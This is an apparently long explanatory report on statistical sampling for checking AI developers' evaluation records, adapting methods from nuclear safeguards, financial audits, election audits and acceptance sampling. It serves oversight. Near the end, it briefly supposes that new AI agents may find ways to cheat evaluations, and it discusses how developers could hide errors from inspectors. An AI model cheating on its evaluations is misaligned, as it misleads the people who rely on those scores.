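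The formula is an approximation that slightly overstates the sample needed because it ignores how each draw changes the population. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method reduces the sample by at most three items in any case relevant to safeguards. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, warns that other approximations used in audits of nuclear material can also give samples that are too small. A computer can do the exact calculation instantly, so an inspector of evaluation records has little reason to rely on the approximation except for planning.

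The safeguards inspector has the advantage of being able to calculate d, the minimum number of containers a thief would have to falsify, from the amount of material that matters and the amount in each container. This calculation assumes that all containers hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when they don't, which makes d uncertain. Claim B has no such minimum, so the inspector has to choose d by judgement.

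The IAEA manual also covers thefts split among several groups of containers. For a plant with seven groups, it sizes each group's sample as if all 1,500 kg were missing from that group, then tests three ways of dividing the theft among the groups. The overall chance of missing the theft is between 4.3% and 4.9% in all three cases. An inspector checking claim B can get similar protection by reading the same share of runs from every task. Reading 52 of the 200 runs for each of the 500 tasks gives a 95% or better chance of finding at least one of the 10 attempts, whether they all occurred in one task or in ten different ones.

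### When runs resemble each other

Reading many runs of the same task is quicker than switching tasks, because the inspector has to understand the task only once. An inspector might therefore pick 10 tasks and read 30 runs from each. But the inspector would learn much less from these 300 transcripts than from 300 drawn from the whole submission, because runs of the same task tend to go right or wrong together.

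Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs the inspector reads from each task and r is the intraclass correlation. The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike two runs of the same task are than two runs of different tasks. It is 0 if sharing a task makes no difference and 1 if every run of a task has the same result. With m = 30 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 300 runs give as much information as about 77 independent runs (300 / 3.9). A clean result then limits the error rate to about 3.9% instead of 1%.

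A sample drawn from only a few tasks is less informative when one fault affects every run of a task. Suppose that 5 of the 500 tasks have a wrong answer key, which makes 1% of the scores unreliable. If the inspector draws 300 runs at random from all 100,000, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one run from those 5 tasks. If the inspector instead picks 10 tasks at random and reads 30 runs from each, the chance is only about 10%.

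Drawing individual runs at random avoids the problem of clustered errors. The formula (1 − p)^n then holds even if all the errors are in one task, because each run has the same chance of selection. Clustering would still matter if the inspector wanted to predict how agents would do on new tasks, since the submission contains only 500 tasks.

In auditing, a block sample consists of neighbouring records, and it can be too small even when it contains many of them. An AICPA guide gives the example of an auditor who checks every payment voucher from three days of the year. The guide counts this as a sample of three from about 250 business days, however many vouchers it includes, and three days are generally too few to support a conclusion.

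Taking every hundredth or thousandth record can also skew the sample if the file's order repeats at a matching interval. The guide's example is a construction company's payroll that lists each crew leader followed by nine workers. Someone who takes every tenth name will get either all the crew leaders or none. Similarly, if an evaluation file is sorted by task, with 200 attempts at each, taking every 200th row would select the same numbered attempt at every task. If the developer ran all the first attempts before fixing a bug, the sample would contain either all of those runs or none.

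Inspectors of plant shipments have a similar problem when pests cluster in one part of a shipment. The international standard, *ISPM No. 31 Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, has separate formulas for small shipments, large shipments and clustered pests. The beta-binomial formula, used for clustered pests, allows the infestation rate to vary across a shipment.

### What 95% confidence means

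An inspector who reads 300 randomly chosen refusals and finds none wrong can report with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all the refusals are wrong. The 95% means that if inspectors used this method on many submissions, the upper bounds they calculated would be at or above the true error rate at least 95% of the time. The blog Decision Science News illustrates this with simulated samples from processes with known defect rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%.

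The probability that this developer's error rate is below 1% also depends on how common bad submissions are, so it can differ from the 95% confidence level. Suppose that 1% of the transcripts are wrong in every bad submission and 0.1% in every good one. A sample of 300 will come back clean for about 5% of the bad submissions and 74% of the good ones. If half of all submissions are bad, about 6% of the clean samples will come from bad ones. That share rises to 37% if nine in ten submissions are bad and falls below 1% if only one in ten is, but the inspector would report 95% confidence in all three cases.

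Bayesian statistics makes this dependence explicit. The inspector starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate before any records are read, and then updates it with the sample. If the prior treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 300 clean readings give a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.99%, almost the same bound as the rule of three gives. The Jeffreys prior, also supposedly neutral, gives more weight to very low and very high rates. With that prior, the bound falls to 0.64%.

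Priors matter most when the sample contains no errors, because there is then little evidence to outweigh them. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should therefore use a prior that represents what they know, rather than one meant to be neutral. In an outside inspection, it is unclear whose knowledge the prior should represent. The developer might cite its careful staff, while a critic might cite its commercial incentives, and the choice of prior could decide the result. A confidence bound avoids that dispute, but readers still have to decide how much to trust the developer.

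ISO (2022), the international standards body, offers sampling plans for audits and product inspections in which the auditor sets a level of trust, based for example on earlier inspections, that can reduce the sample size. A developer making its first submission would have no record of earlier inspections to support that trust.

Another criticism, made in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that combining several upper bounds accumulates the pessimism in each. Suppose the inspector reads 75 refusals from each of four equally large batches and finds no errors. The rule of three gives a bound of 4% for each batch, and averaging the four gives 4% for the whole. Pooling the same 300 readings gives 1%. An inspector should therefore publish the number of transcripts read and errors found in each batch, so that others can combine the counts instead of the bounds.

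The 5% also covers only sampling risk, not missing records or misread transcripts. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, a paper about training safeguards inspectors, likewise distinguishes the probability of selecting a bad item from the probability of identifying it.

### How audit firms choose sample sizes

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked the national offices of the Big Four accounting firms and two other international firms how they sample. For tests of a company's internal controls, the firms usually choose a sample size by assuming they will find no deviations. Most use a confidence level of 90% or 95% and a tolerable deviation rate between 5% and 10%, which leads to samples of 22 to 59 items. Both sample sizes follow from (1 − p)^n, the probability of finding no deviations in n items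 when the true deviation rate is p.

When auditors check individual amounts, most samples contain between 10 and 100 items. The required confidence ranges from about 95% down to 30%, which one firm accepts when the account carries little risk and the auditor's other tests are effective.

These samples would be far too small for claim A. AICPA notes that auditors combine each sample with other evidence about the same account. An AI inspector may not have such evidence.

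The firms disagree about what to do when a sample contains a deviation. Two told Christensen and colleagues that the auditor can double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations appear. This adds little risk if the auditor does it only when the first sample contains a single deviation. With a first sample of 60 and a true deviation rate of 5%, it raises the chance of wrongly accepting the control from 4.6% to about 5.3%. Another firm said it typically doesn't extend the sample because the auditor would probably find more deviations.

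Auditors have also long disagreed about whether to use statistics at all. Early in the twentieth century, American companies grew too large for auditors to check every transaction, so auditors began choosing samples by judgement. In 1955 the profession published a study in which several accountants decided how much to sample in the same imaginary audit. Their answers showed no clear pattern. Some auditors then took up statistical methods, while others questioned whether they belonged in auditing. In 1962 a committee of the profession concluded that auditing standards permitted statistical methods, and the 1981 standard allowed both statistical sampling and sampling by judgement.

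The 2015 survey found the firms evenly divided over statistical methods for tests of controls, although four of the six emphasised them for checking amounts. Firms that allow judgement generally base their guidance on statistical theory, so the approaches differ less than this division suggests. The PCAOB expects a properly designed nonstatistical sample to be at least about as large as an efficient statistical one.

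Supporters of statistical sampling argue that it is the only way to measure the risk of a wrong conclusion. Critics object to the cost of training auditors, designing each sample and selecting the items, which can be high when a company's records are poorly organised. The AICPA accepts that a well-designed judgemental sample can be as effective, but sees no reason in principle why it should give more assurance than a statistical sample of the same size.

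Much of the practical dispute concerns haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a deliberate pattern but also without random numbers. Five of the six firms allow it for tests of controls, and only one of the five requires a larger sample to compensate. Christensen and colleagues note that drawing a random sample is easy with ordinary spreadsheet software and cite evidence that auditors may struggle to choose unbiased samples by hand.

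Cost is an even weaker reason to avoid random sampling for evaluation records, because the transcripts are already on a computer and a short program can number them and draw 300 at random. The developer has a direct interest in the result and may dispute it, and a random draw lets the inspector show that nobody chose the transcripts to make the model look good or bad. The inspector can also use judgement to pick suspicious transcripts to read, but should not add these to the random sample when calculating an error rate.

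## Sampling more heavily where errors matter most

With a simple random sample, the inspector spends most of the time on the most common kind of transcript, whether or not errors there matter much. An inspector can give some transcripts a higher chance of selection than others and still calculate the sampling risk, as long as every transcript's chance is known and above zero. Hand-picking suspicious transcripts doesn't meet this condition because the other transcripts' chances of selection are unknown.

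### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the inspector divides the sampling frame into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The recorded score is an obvious way to divide evaluation records, because the developer supplies one for every transcript and a recorded failure can be wrong only if it should have been a success.

Claim C is that agents solved 30% of 100,000 attempts. Suppose the true figure is 40% because the grader rejected 10,000 correct answers. Those 10,000 are all among the 70,000 recorded failures, so one in seven failures is misgraded. An inspector who reads 20 random failures has a 95% chance of finding at least one misgraded answer, since (6/7)^20 is about 4.6%. If the inspector sampled from all attempts instead, where only one in ten is misgraded, they would need to read 29 for the same chance.

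The saving is larger when the suspect stratum is smaller. If the true success rate is 25%, then 5,000 of the 30,000 recorded successes are false. The inspector needs to read 17 randomly chosen successes to have a 95% chance of finding a false one, compared with 59 attempts drawn from the whole set. But reading only successes reveals nothing about the failures, so estimating the true success rate requires sampling both.

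To make that estimate, the inspector multiplies the success rate found in each stratum by the stratum's share of all attempts and adds the results. The variance of the estimate, which is its average squared distance from the truth over repeated samples, is

variance = Σ (N_h/N)² × S_h² × (1/n_h − 1/N_h)

Here N is the total number of transcripts, N_h is the number in stratum h, n_h is the number the inspector reads from it, and S_h is the standard deviation of the results within it. For yes-or-no results, S_h is about √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of yes results in the stratum. If every result in a stratum is the same, S_h is zero and a single reading is enough. For a fixed total of n readings, the variance is lowest when

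n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_j S_j

In Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, the inspector reads more records from larger strata and strata where the results vary more.

Suppose that 10% of the recorded successes in claim C and 1% of the recorded failures are wrong, and that the inspector has time for 400 readings. If she samples in proportion to the size of the strata, she reads 120 successes and 280 failures, and the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.92 percentage points. Under Neyman allocation she reads 226 successes and 174 failures, and the standard error falls to 0.80. Proportional sampling would need about 530 readings to reach the same precision. Dividing the records into strata matters more than the exact allocation. If she ignored the recorded scores and reported the share of 400 random attempts that had really succeeded, the standard error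 would be 2.2 points.

Neyman allocation does not always assign most of the readings to the stratum with the higher error rate. If 10% of the 9,500 recorded compliances in claim A and 0.1% of the 1,890,500 recorded refusals were wrong, the inspector should still take about 95% of the readings from the refusals because there are so many more of them.

The inspector doesn't know the S_h values in advance but can estimate them from a pilot sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes audits of AI outputs in which reviewers first read 10 outputs from every stratum and use the results to allocate the remaining readings. If all 10 outputs in a stratum are correct, the plain formula would set S_h to zero and allocate no more readings to that stratum. The method therefore adds half a correct output and half an incorrect one to the pilot's counts, which raises S_h from zero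 to about 0.21.

Another solution is to use an automatic grader to predict where the results vary, but this can make the estimate less accurate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested it on 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had already checked. They grouped each system's 1,000 answers into ten strata by automatic score. Compared with proportional sampling from the same strata, allocation based on the scores lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5%, and raised it for the other six, by as much as 71.7%. In the worst case, the grader rated the answers in the top stratum as almost certainly good, so the researchers' formula cut the number of answers sampled there from 25 to five, although people had approved only 77% of the answers in that stratum.

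Liu and colleagues suggest starting with proportional sampling within strata and using a more elaborate design only when evidence supports it. The gains from unequal allocation also seem modest in many cases. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that it reduces human reviews by at most 12.9%, even when an AI judge is far more reliable in one stratum than in the other.

### Monetary unit sampling

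Neyman allocation produces an accurate average, but it treats every wrong transcript as equally important. Auditors have a similar problem, because an error in a $50,000 invoice usually matters more than one in a $50 invoice. Monetary unit sampling, which the AICPA guide calls probability-proportional-to-size sampling, gives every dollar in the accounts the same chance of selection, so auditors are more likely to check larger entries.

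The auditor first calculates a sampling interval by dividing the tolerable error by a reliability factor. For a 5% risk of incorrect acceptance, the factor is 3, the same number as in the rule of three. In one of the guide's examples, the accounts total $500,000 and the auditor can tolerate $15,000 of error. The interval is $5,000, so the auditor makes 100 selections.

The auditor then picks a random starting point between $1 and $5,000, for example $2,000, and goes through the ledger keeping a running total. The auditor selects the entry that contains the 2,000th dollar, then the one that contains the 7,000th, and so on. An entry of $2,500 has a 50% chance of selection, and an entry of $5,000 or more is certain to be selected.

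If the auditor finds no errors, there is at most about a 5% risk that the accounts are overstated by more than $15,000. If an entry is only partly wrong, the auditor multiplies the interval by the fraction of the entry that is wrong, called the tainting. For example, if an entry recorded at $100 should have been $30, the tainting is 70% and the projected error is 70% of the $5,000 interval, or $3,500.

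The auditor also needs an upper limit that allows for sampling risk. At a 5% risk, the reliability factor is 3.00 for no errors, 4.75 for one and 6.30 for two, so the first error adds 1.75 and the second 1.55. The auditor ranks the projected errors from largest to smallest and multiplies each by the corresponding increase. In the guide's example, the sample contains five entries with taintings of 100%, 75%, 50%, 10% and 5%, which together add $19,253. The auditor then adds the $15,000 that applies even to a sample with no errors, and a $1,000 error that needs no projection because its entry is larger than the interval. The upper limit is $35,253, although the errors found total only $1,426. That limit is more than twice the tolerable error, so the sample would not support the accounts.

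### Using harm or influence instead of money

An inspector can follow the same procedure with severity weights instead of dollar amounts. Suppose a recorded refusal has a weight of 1 if the request was mild, 10 if it was serious and 100 if a full answer could have helped someone kill many people. The table shows nine transcripts with a total weight of 135. With an interval of 45 and a random start of 30, the selection points are 30, 75 and 120.

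| Transcript | Severity weight | Running total | Selection points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | |
| 3 | 100 | 111 | 30 and 75 |
| 4 | 10 | 121 | 120 |
| 5 | 1 | 122 | |
| 6 | 10 | 132 | |
| 7 | 1 | 133 | |
| 8 | 1 | 134 | |
| 9 | 1 | 135 | |

The inspector reads transcripts 3 and 4. Transcript 3 would be selected whatever the random start, because its weight is greater than the interval. Each transcript with a weight of 10 has a 22% chance of selection, and each with a weight of 1 has a 2% chance.

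Suppose that the 1,890,500 recorded refusals in claim A include 1,700,000 to mild requests, 180,000 to serious ones and 10,500 to the most dangerous. Their total weight is 4,550,000. If the inspector can tolerate errors that carry 0.5% of this weight, or 22,750, the interval is about 7,583, which gives 600 selections. About 138 of these would be refusals of the most dangerous requests, compared with about three in a simple random sample of 600. If 210 of the 10,500 most dangerous refusals were really compliances, the weighted sample would have about a 94% chance of including at least one, compared with 6% for the simple random sample.

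The disadvantage is that the sample gives less information about the error rate in claim A. A clean result limits the total weight of the wrong refusals to 22,750, which could mean 227 of the most dangerous requests or 22,750 mild ones. The 22,750 mild ones would be 1.2% of all refusals, more than twice the error rate the inspector can tolerate for claim A. An inspector who wants to limit both the harm and the rate has to read more transcripts or draw a second sample.

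A transcript can also be partly wrong. If the model refused a dangerous request but gave away half of the answer, the inspector could count the transcript as 50% wrong. One such transcript among the 600 would raise the upper limit from 0.5% of the total weight to about 0.65%. The rules for measuring these fractions belong in the definition of an error, which the inspector settles beforehand.

For capability scores, a transcript's influence on the headline score may be a better weight than severity. Suppose a developer's headline score is the simple average of two benchmarks, one with 50 runs and the other with 5,000. A wrong result on the first benchmark changes the headline score by a full percentage point, compared with 0.01 points for the second. The inspector should therefore give each run on the first benchmark 100 times the weight of a run on the second. Weights can also reflect how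 error-prone a team's earlier records were, much as clinical trial monitors watch some hospitals more closely than others.

Much of this protection disappears if the developer chooses the weights. The AICPA guide warns that this method never selects entries with a zero balance and assumes that no entry's correct amount is higher than its recorded amount. If the developer labelled the 210 dangerous compliances as mild, the inspector's chance of selecting at least one of them would fall from 94% to about 3%. The upper limit would also be wrong, because the true weight of each of these errors would be 100 times its recorded weight.

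A developer could also weaken the sample by exaggerating how dangerous requests are. If it labelled 100,000 mild requests as highly dangerous, the chance of finding one of the 210 would fall to about 58%, because most of the inspector's sample would be mislabelled requests. Cautious staff could do this without meaning to weaken the sample.

The inspector should therefore set the weights from the text of the requests, without looking at the scores. This is feasible for a few thousand distinct requests. If there are too many, the inspector can use the developer's labels, but should check a separate random sample of them and state in the report that the conclusion depends on those labels.

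### Why repeated looks raise the risk

In all the plans so far, the inspector chooses the number of readings in advance. The right number is hard to choose because it depends on how many errors the sample turns out to contain. An inspector may want to stop early if the records are clean, or read more if the result is unclear.

An ordinary test loses its 5% guarantee if the inspector extends the sample each time it fails. The inspector could test claim A by reading 600 refusals and allowing no errors, 950 and allowing one, 1,260 and allowing two, or about 1,550 and allowing three. Any one of these plans is sound on its own. But suppose that exactly 0.5% of the refusals are wrong, and that the inspector starts with the first plan and moves on to the next each time the sample fails. The risk of wrongly accepting the claim is 5% at the first look, 7.6% by the second, 9.4% by the third and 10.8%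 by the fourth, because each look gives a false claim another chance to pass.

Researchers can make the same mistake when testing AI agents. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents in games with hidden information, includes an experiment with artificially added effects. In that experiment, stopping the first time an ordinary confidence interval crossed the threshold often meant claiming success earlier than a valid sequential test would have allowed.

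### Risk-limiting election audits

Election auditors have developed a solution, the risk-limiting audit. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, describe four conducted in Marin, Santa Cruz and Yolo counties in 2008, which they believe were the first. Many states already required officials to recount some ballots by hand, but the laws usually set a fixed share, such as 1% of precincts in California. Such a rule gives officials no way to decide whether the errors they find mean they should keep counting.

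Earlier statistical methods gave the sample size needed for a good chance of finding at least one error if the reported winner really lost. But a scanner and a person will almost inevitably disagree about a few marks on paper ballots, so finding one error is not very informative. In a risk-limiting audit, officials instead test whether they would probably have found more errors than they did if the reported outcome were wrong. They keep counting until the evidence for that outcome is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the maximum chance that they will stop before a full count if the reported outcome is wrong.

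An inspector with two million transcripts cannot fall back on reading them all, so if the evidence is still too weak when time runs out, the inspector should report that the claim is unconfirmed. The developer may object when the sample contains few errors, but accepting the claim at that point would break the risk limit. Hall and colleagues also concluded that their methods were too complex for routine large-scale use, partly because officials struggled to export data from commercial election software. Inspectors of evaluation records may have the same problem if every developer stores transcripts in its own format.

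### Testing by betting

Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, carry out risk-limiting audits with a test that works like a series of bets. For claim A, the inspector starts with one imaginary dollar and bets against the statement that at least 0.5% of the recorded refusals are wrong. Each correct refusal multiplies the money by 1.004, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.204.

If exactly 0.5% of the refusals are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.995 × 1.004 + 0.005 × 0.204, which is 1, so the game is fair. At any higher error rate, the inspector loses money on average. According to Ville's inequality, a player who starts a fair or losing game with one dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the inspector reaches $20, the statement is probably false and the inspector can accept the refusals. The risk of accepting them wrongly is at most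 5%, no matter how many times the inspector checks the total.

With these bets, the inspector reaches $20 after 751 clean readings, compared with about 600 for the ordinary test. Each error adds about 400 readings. If 0.1% of the refusals are wrong, the inspector would typically need about 1,250 readings. With the largest possible bet, the inspector reaches $20 after 598 clean readings but loses everything at the first error. Inspectors can change the size of the bet as they go, provided they choose each bet before seeing the next transcript.

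An inspector can also play this game against every possible error rate at once. After each reading, the inspector rules out the rates against which the money has reached $20. The remaining rates form an interval, and the series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. There is at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has this guarantee only at one sample size chosen in advance. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that auditors can stop as soon as the whole interval supports the reported result, or continue for more assurance without exceeding the risk limit.

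To let outsiders check that the inspector stopped properly, *AV-AIVAT* recommends publishing the stopping rule, the earliest point at which the test could have stopped, the point at which it did stop, and the exact records used up to then.

### Risk-limiting financial audits

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines betting tests with monetary sampling. The auditor estimates what share of a company's total recorded amount is misstated, checking transactions one at a time or in small batches and stopping when the confidence sequence is narrower than a chosen width. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers funded the research.

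If transaction i makes up a share π(i) of the total and a fraction f(i) of it is misstated, the quantity to estimate is the sum of π(i) × f(i). The auditor can change the chances of selection after every reading. To keep this from biasing the estimate, the auditor replaces each result with

Z = f(i) × π(i) / q(i)

where q(i) is the chance that transaction i had of being the next selection. The ratio π(i)/q(i) is an importance weight. It makes an error count for more if the auditor was unlikely to select it.

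An inspector can use importance weights to estimate the plain error rate in claim A from the severity-weighted sample. An error in a refusal of a mild request would count as 2.4 errors, because the inspector was less likely to select that record than in a simple random sample. An error in a refusal of a highly dangerous request would count as 0.024 errors.

The auditor then bets on the Z values. For each candidate value m of the misstated share, the money after reading t is

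W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t × (Z_t − μ_t))

Here λ_t is the size of the bet, and μ_t is how much of m would still be undiscovered if m were correct. As before, the auditor rules out any value of m if betting against it brings the money to $20, at a 5% risk of error.

Shekhar and colleagues showed that it is best to select each transaction with a probability approximately proportional to the amount of money misstated in it. Every Z would then be the same, and the estimate would have no sampling variation. The auditor does not know these amounts, but can instead select transactions in proportion to their recorded amounts, as in monetary unit sampling, or in proportion to the recorded amount multiplied by a prediction of how misstated the transaction is. An AI system that reads invoices and receipts could make these predictions.

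The second method needs predictions with a known level of accuracy. If their accuracy is uncertain, the auditor can select transactions by amount and use the predictions only to adjust the results, a technique called a control variate. For example, if the selected transactions had unusually high predicted errors, the auditor would adjust the estimate downwards. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely earlier predictions matched what the auditor found, so poor predictions soon have little effect. An inspector could therefore use an AI program that flags suspicious transcripts even if its accuracy is uncertain.

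In the researchers' simulations, selecting transactions by amount gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in all four settings. To reach a width of five percentage points, uniform sampling generally required checking every transaction, unless the auditor also used the simple limits that follow from the amounts already checked. Using predictions to choose transactions reduced the work further when the predictions were within 10% of the true misstated fractions. The control variates also helped, and helped more when the predictions correlated more closely with the truth.

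The researchers then tried the method on house sales in King County, Washington, treating the prices as recorded amounts. Again, selecting by amount required far fewer checks than uniform sampling. Control variates reduced the number further, and by more when the correlation between predictions and truth was 0.82 than when it was 0.71.

These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were far from those of an evaluation inspection. The misstatements were artificial even in the housing data, and the sets contained only about 200 to 250 transactions. In the simulations, either the large or the small transactions were 40% to 50% misstated, whereas nearly all of an AI developer's transcripts may be correct. A width of five points might be enough for claim C, but it would be far too large for checking a compliance rate of 0.5%.

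Confident predictions can also slow down a betting test. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, studied how to decide from a few human labels whether an update had made a model more accurate. An AI judge assessed every prompt, and under Neyman allocation people rarely checked the prompts on which the judge was confident. An error on one of these prompts would carry an enormous importance weight. Every bet has to be small enough that such an error wouldn't wipe out the money, so the money grows slowly even if the judge never makes one. In their tests of Neyman allocation, people had to label more prompts with a judge that was 99.9% accurate than with one that was 93.3% accurate.

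Zhou and colleagues set a minimum chance of selection for each prompt, based on how far the true result could fall below the judge's prediction. They also mix in some uniform sampling, which supplies a quarter of the selection probability at the first draw and less as labels accumulate. They found that their method needed fewer labels than the other methods they tried.

### Keeping the selection unpredictable

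A developer that knows how the inspector targets the sample might hide its errors where the inspector is least likely to look. But this knowledge does not help the developer much if each transcript's chance of selection is proportional to its harm and the inspector has set the weights correctly. If errors carry 0.5% of the total weight, 600 selections have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether they are a few dangerous transcripts or thousands of mild ones.

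Choosing transcripts because they look suspicious is easier to exploit than choosing them in proportion to harm. If the inspector reads only what a screening program flags, a developer that has the program can find out which errors it misses. An inspector with time for 1,200 readings could make 600 selections in proportion to harm and use the other 600 for the transcripts that look most suspicious. The first 600 would give the same protection as before, even if the developer had found a way to evade the screening program completely.

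The developer must also be unable to predict which transcripts will be sampled. Inspectors usually draw samples with a computer program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into apparently random numbers. Anyone who has the seed, the program and the list of transcripts can repeat the draw and confirm that the inspector did not choose the sample by hand. But a developer that learned the seed early could also work out which transcripts the inspector would read and correct only those.

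The inspector should therefore draw the seed after the developer has handed over the final records and scores. In election audits, according to Hall and colleagues, officials must likewise report the vote totals for each batch of ballots before anyone selects batches to count by hand. The numbered list of transcripts must also be final, like the manifest that lists where every ballot is, because moving one row can change which transcripts the program selects.

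The seed must also be long. A four-digit seed allows only 10,000 possible samples, and a developer could generate all of them in advance. If each sample contained 600 of the 1,890,500 recorded refusals, about 79,000 refusals would not be in any sample, and the developer could safely put its errors among those. A twenty-digit seed would make this search impossible in practice.

An inspector who chose the seed alone could try several and keep the one that gave the most damaging sample. To prevent this, the inspector and the developer could roll ten-sided dice together 20 times and use the digits, in order, as the seed. They need to do this only once, even for a sequential inspection, because the program can use the seed to shuffle all the transcripts. The inspector then reads from the top until the results meet the test's stopping rule or time runs out.

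## Accept-or-reject rules when a developer submits repeatedly

A developer that releases a model every few weeks produces a new set of records with each release. If the inspector devises a new test each time, the two sides will argue about it, so there is a case for a fixed rule that both know beforehand. Acceptance sampling provides one. Its main purpose, according to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate how good it is.

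### Two plans and their curves

*Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a plan for inspecting a lot, or batch, by two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c. The lot passes if the sample contains no more than c defective items.

The two sides also agree on two error rates. The acceptable quality level, or AQL, is a rate the buyer will accept, and the producer's risk is the chance that a lot at that level fails. The rejectable quality level is a rate the buyer wants to keep out, and the consumer's risk is the chance that a lot at that level passes. In auditing, the rejectable level corresponds to the tolerable error rate, and the consumer's risk corresponds to the risk of incorrect acceptance.

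The operating characteristic curve plots the chance of acceptance against the true error rate, as *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* describes. With c = 0, a lot passes only if the sample is clean, so the chance is again (1 − p)^n. With c = 1, the chance of finding exactly one error, n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), is added to that. For two plans that each take 300 of the recorded refusals in claim A, the curves run as follows:

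| Share of refusals that are wrong | Chance of passing, c = 0 | Chance of passing, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.3% | 41% | 77% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 56% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 2% |

If no errors are allowed, a careful developer whose grader mislabels one refusal in a thousand fails about a quarter of the time. It then has to regrade 1.9 million transcripts or publish an unverified claim, even though its records are good. Allowing one error cuts its failure rate to 4% but puts the public at more risk, because a developer with 18,900 compliances hidden among its refusals then passes one time in five instead of one in twenty.

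The inspector can avoid this trade-off only by reading more records. A sample of 473 with one error allowed passes the lot with a 1% error rate 5% of the time and the lot with a 0.1% error rate 92% of the time. For claim A's stricter limit of 0.5%, doubling each sample from 300 to 600 gives almost the same two curves with every error rate halved.

The AQL is the worst quality that the procedure will pass 95% of the time. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, notes that most people mistake it for an upper limit on the defects in accepted goods. A plan with an AQL of 1% may in fact pass half the lots that are 10% defective. A regulator who announced only an AQL would therefore tell the public how the rule treats good developers but not how it treats bad ones.

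### From wartime bullets to ISO 2859

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, popularised acceptance sampling, and the American military applied it to bullets during the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so the military could not test them all. In 1942 Dodge described a system that adjusted the amount of inspection based on earlier results, which would protect the buyer and encourage the producer to control its own quality.

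That idea became the switching rules of MIL-STD-105, the American military standard. Brown and Rutemiller, in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling*, set out the rules in the 1963 version:

| Change | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of any five consecutive lots fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive lots pass |
| Tightened to discontinued | Ten consecutive lots remain on tightened inspection |
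| Normal to reduced (optional) | Ten consecutive lots pass with few defects in total, and production is steady |
| Reduced to normal | A sample has more than c defects |

Tightened inspection usually keeps the same n and lowers c, while reduced inspection uses a much smaller n. The "few defects" condition is strict. With an AQL of 0.4% and 3,000 items inspected over the ten lots, the limit is four defects, whereas a supplier exactly at the AQL would average 12.

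After the military withdrew MIL-STD-105, it continued as two civilian standards. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) reports that the 2003 text of the American standard, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, is still current and that a revision is planned. The international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), reached its third edition in January 2026. The new edition adds skip-lot inspection, which lets some randomly chosen lots from a supplier with a consistently good history pass uninspected. ISO says that the standard covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so its scope does not exclude evaluation transcripts.

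### Do switching rules suit an AI developer?

Suppose the two plans of 300 are used, with c = 1 as normal inspection and c = 0 as tightened. If 1% of a developer's refusals are wrong in every release, there is a 99% chance that at least two of its first five lots fail, which puts the developer on tightened inspection. It will almost never return to normal inspection, because that requires five passes in a row, each with a 5% chance. But if it releases a model every four weeks, the ten lots before discontinuation take another 40 weeks, so the inspector could spend most of a year rejecting claims about models that newer ones have already replaced.

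A careful developer with a 0.1% error rate has only a 1.3% chance of failing two of its first five lots. If it does, it must then pass five lots in a row, with a 74% chance of passing each, and it has only about an even chance of doing so before the tenth lot. This supports a complaint Brown and Rutemiller report, made especially by Japanese manufacturers, that the rules are too severe on suppliers of acceptable goods.

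Brown and Rutemiller also calculated how the full scheme performs in the long run if a supplier's error rate never changes. With an AQL of 0.4% and the largest lots in that set, it accepts 98% of lots when the error rate equals the AQL, 44% at twice the AQL and 13% at three times the AQL. For the smallest lots, the figures are 83%, 56% and 40%, so the scheme is much worse at separating good suppliers from bad ones when samples are small.

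A developer's past lots may be a poor guide to its next one. ISO intends the standard for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and says to treat different processes separately. A new model may mean a new process. A grader that recognises one model's refusals may misread its successor's, and agents may find ways to cheat that their predecessors never tried. If so, ten clean lots from older models are weak grounds for reading fewer records from the new one.

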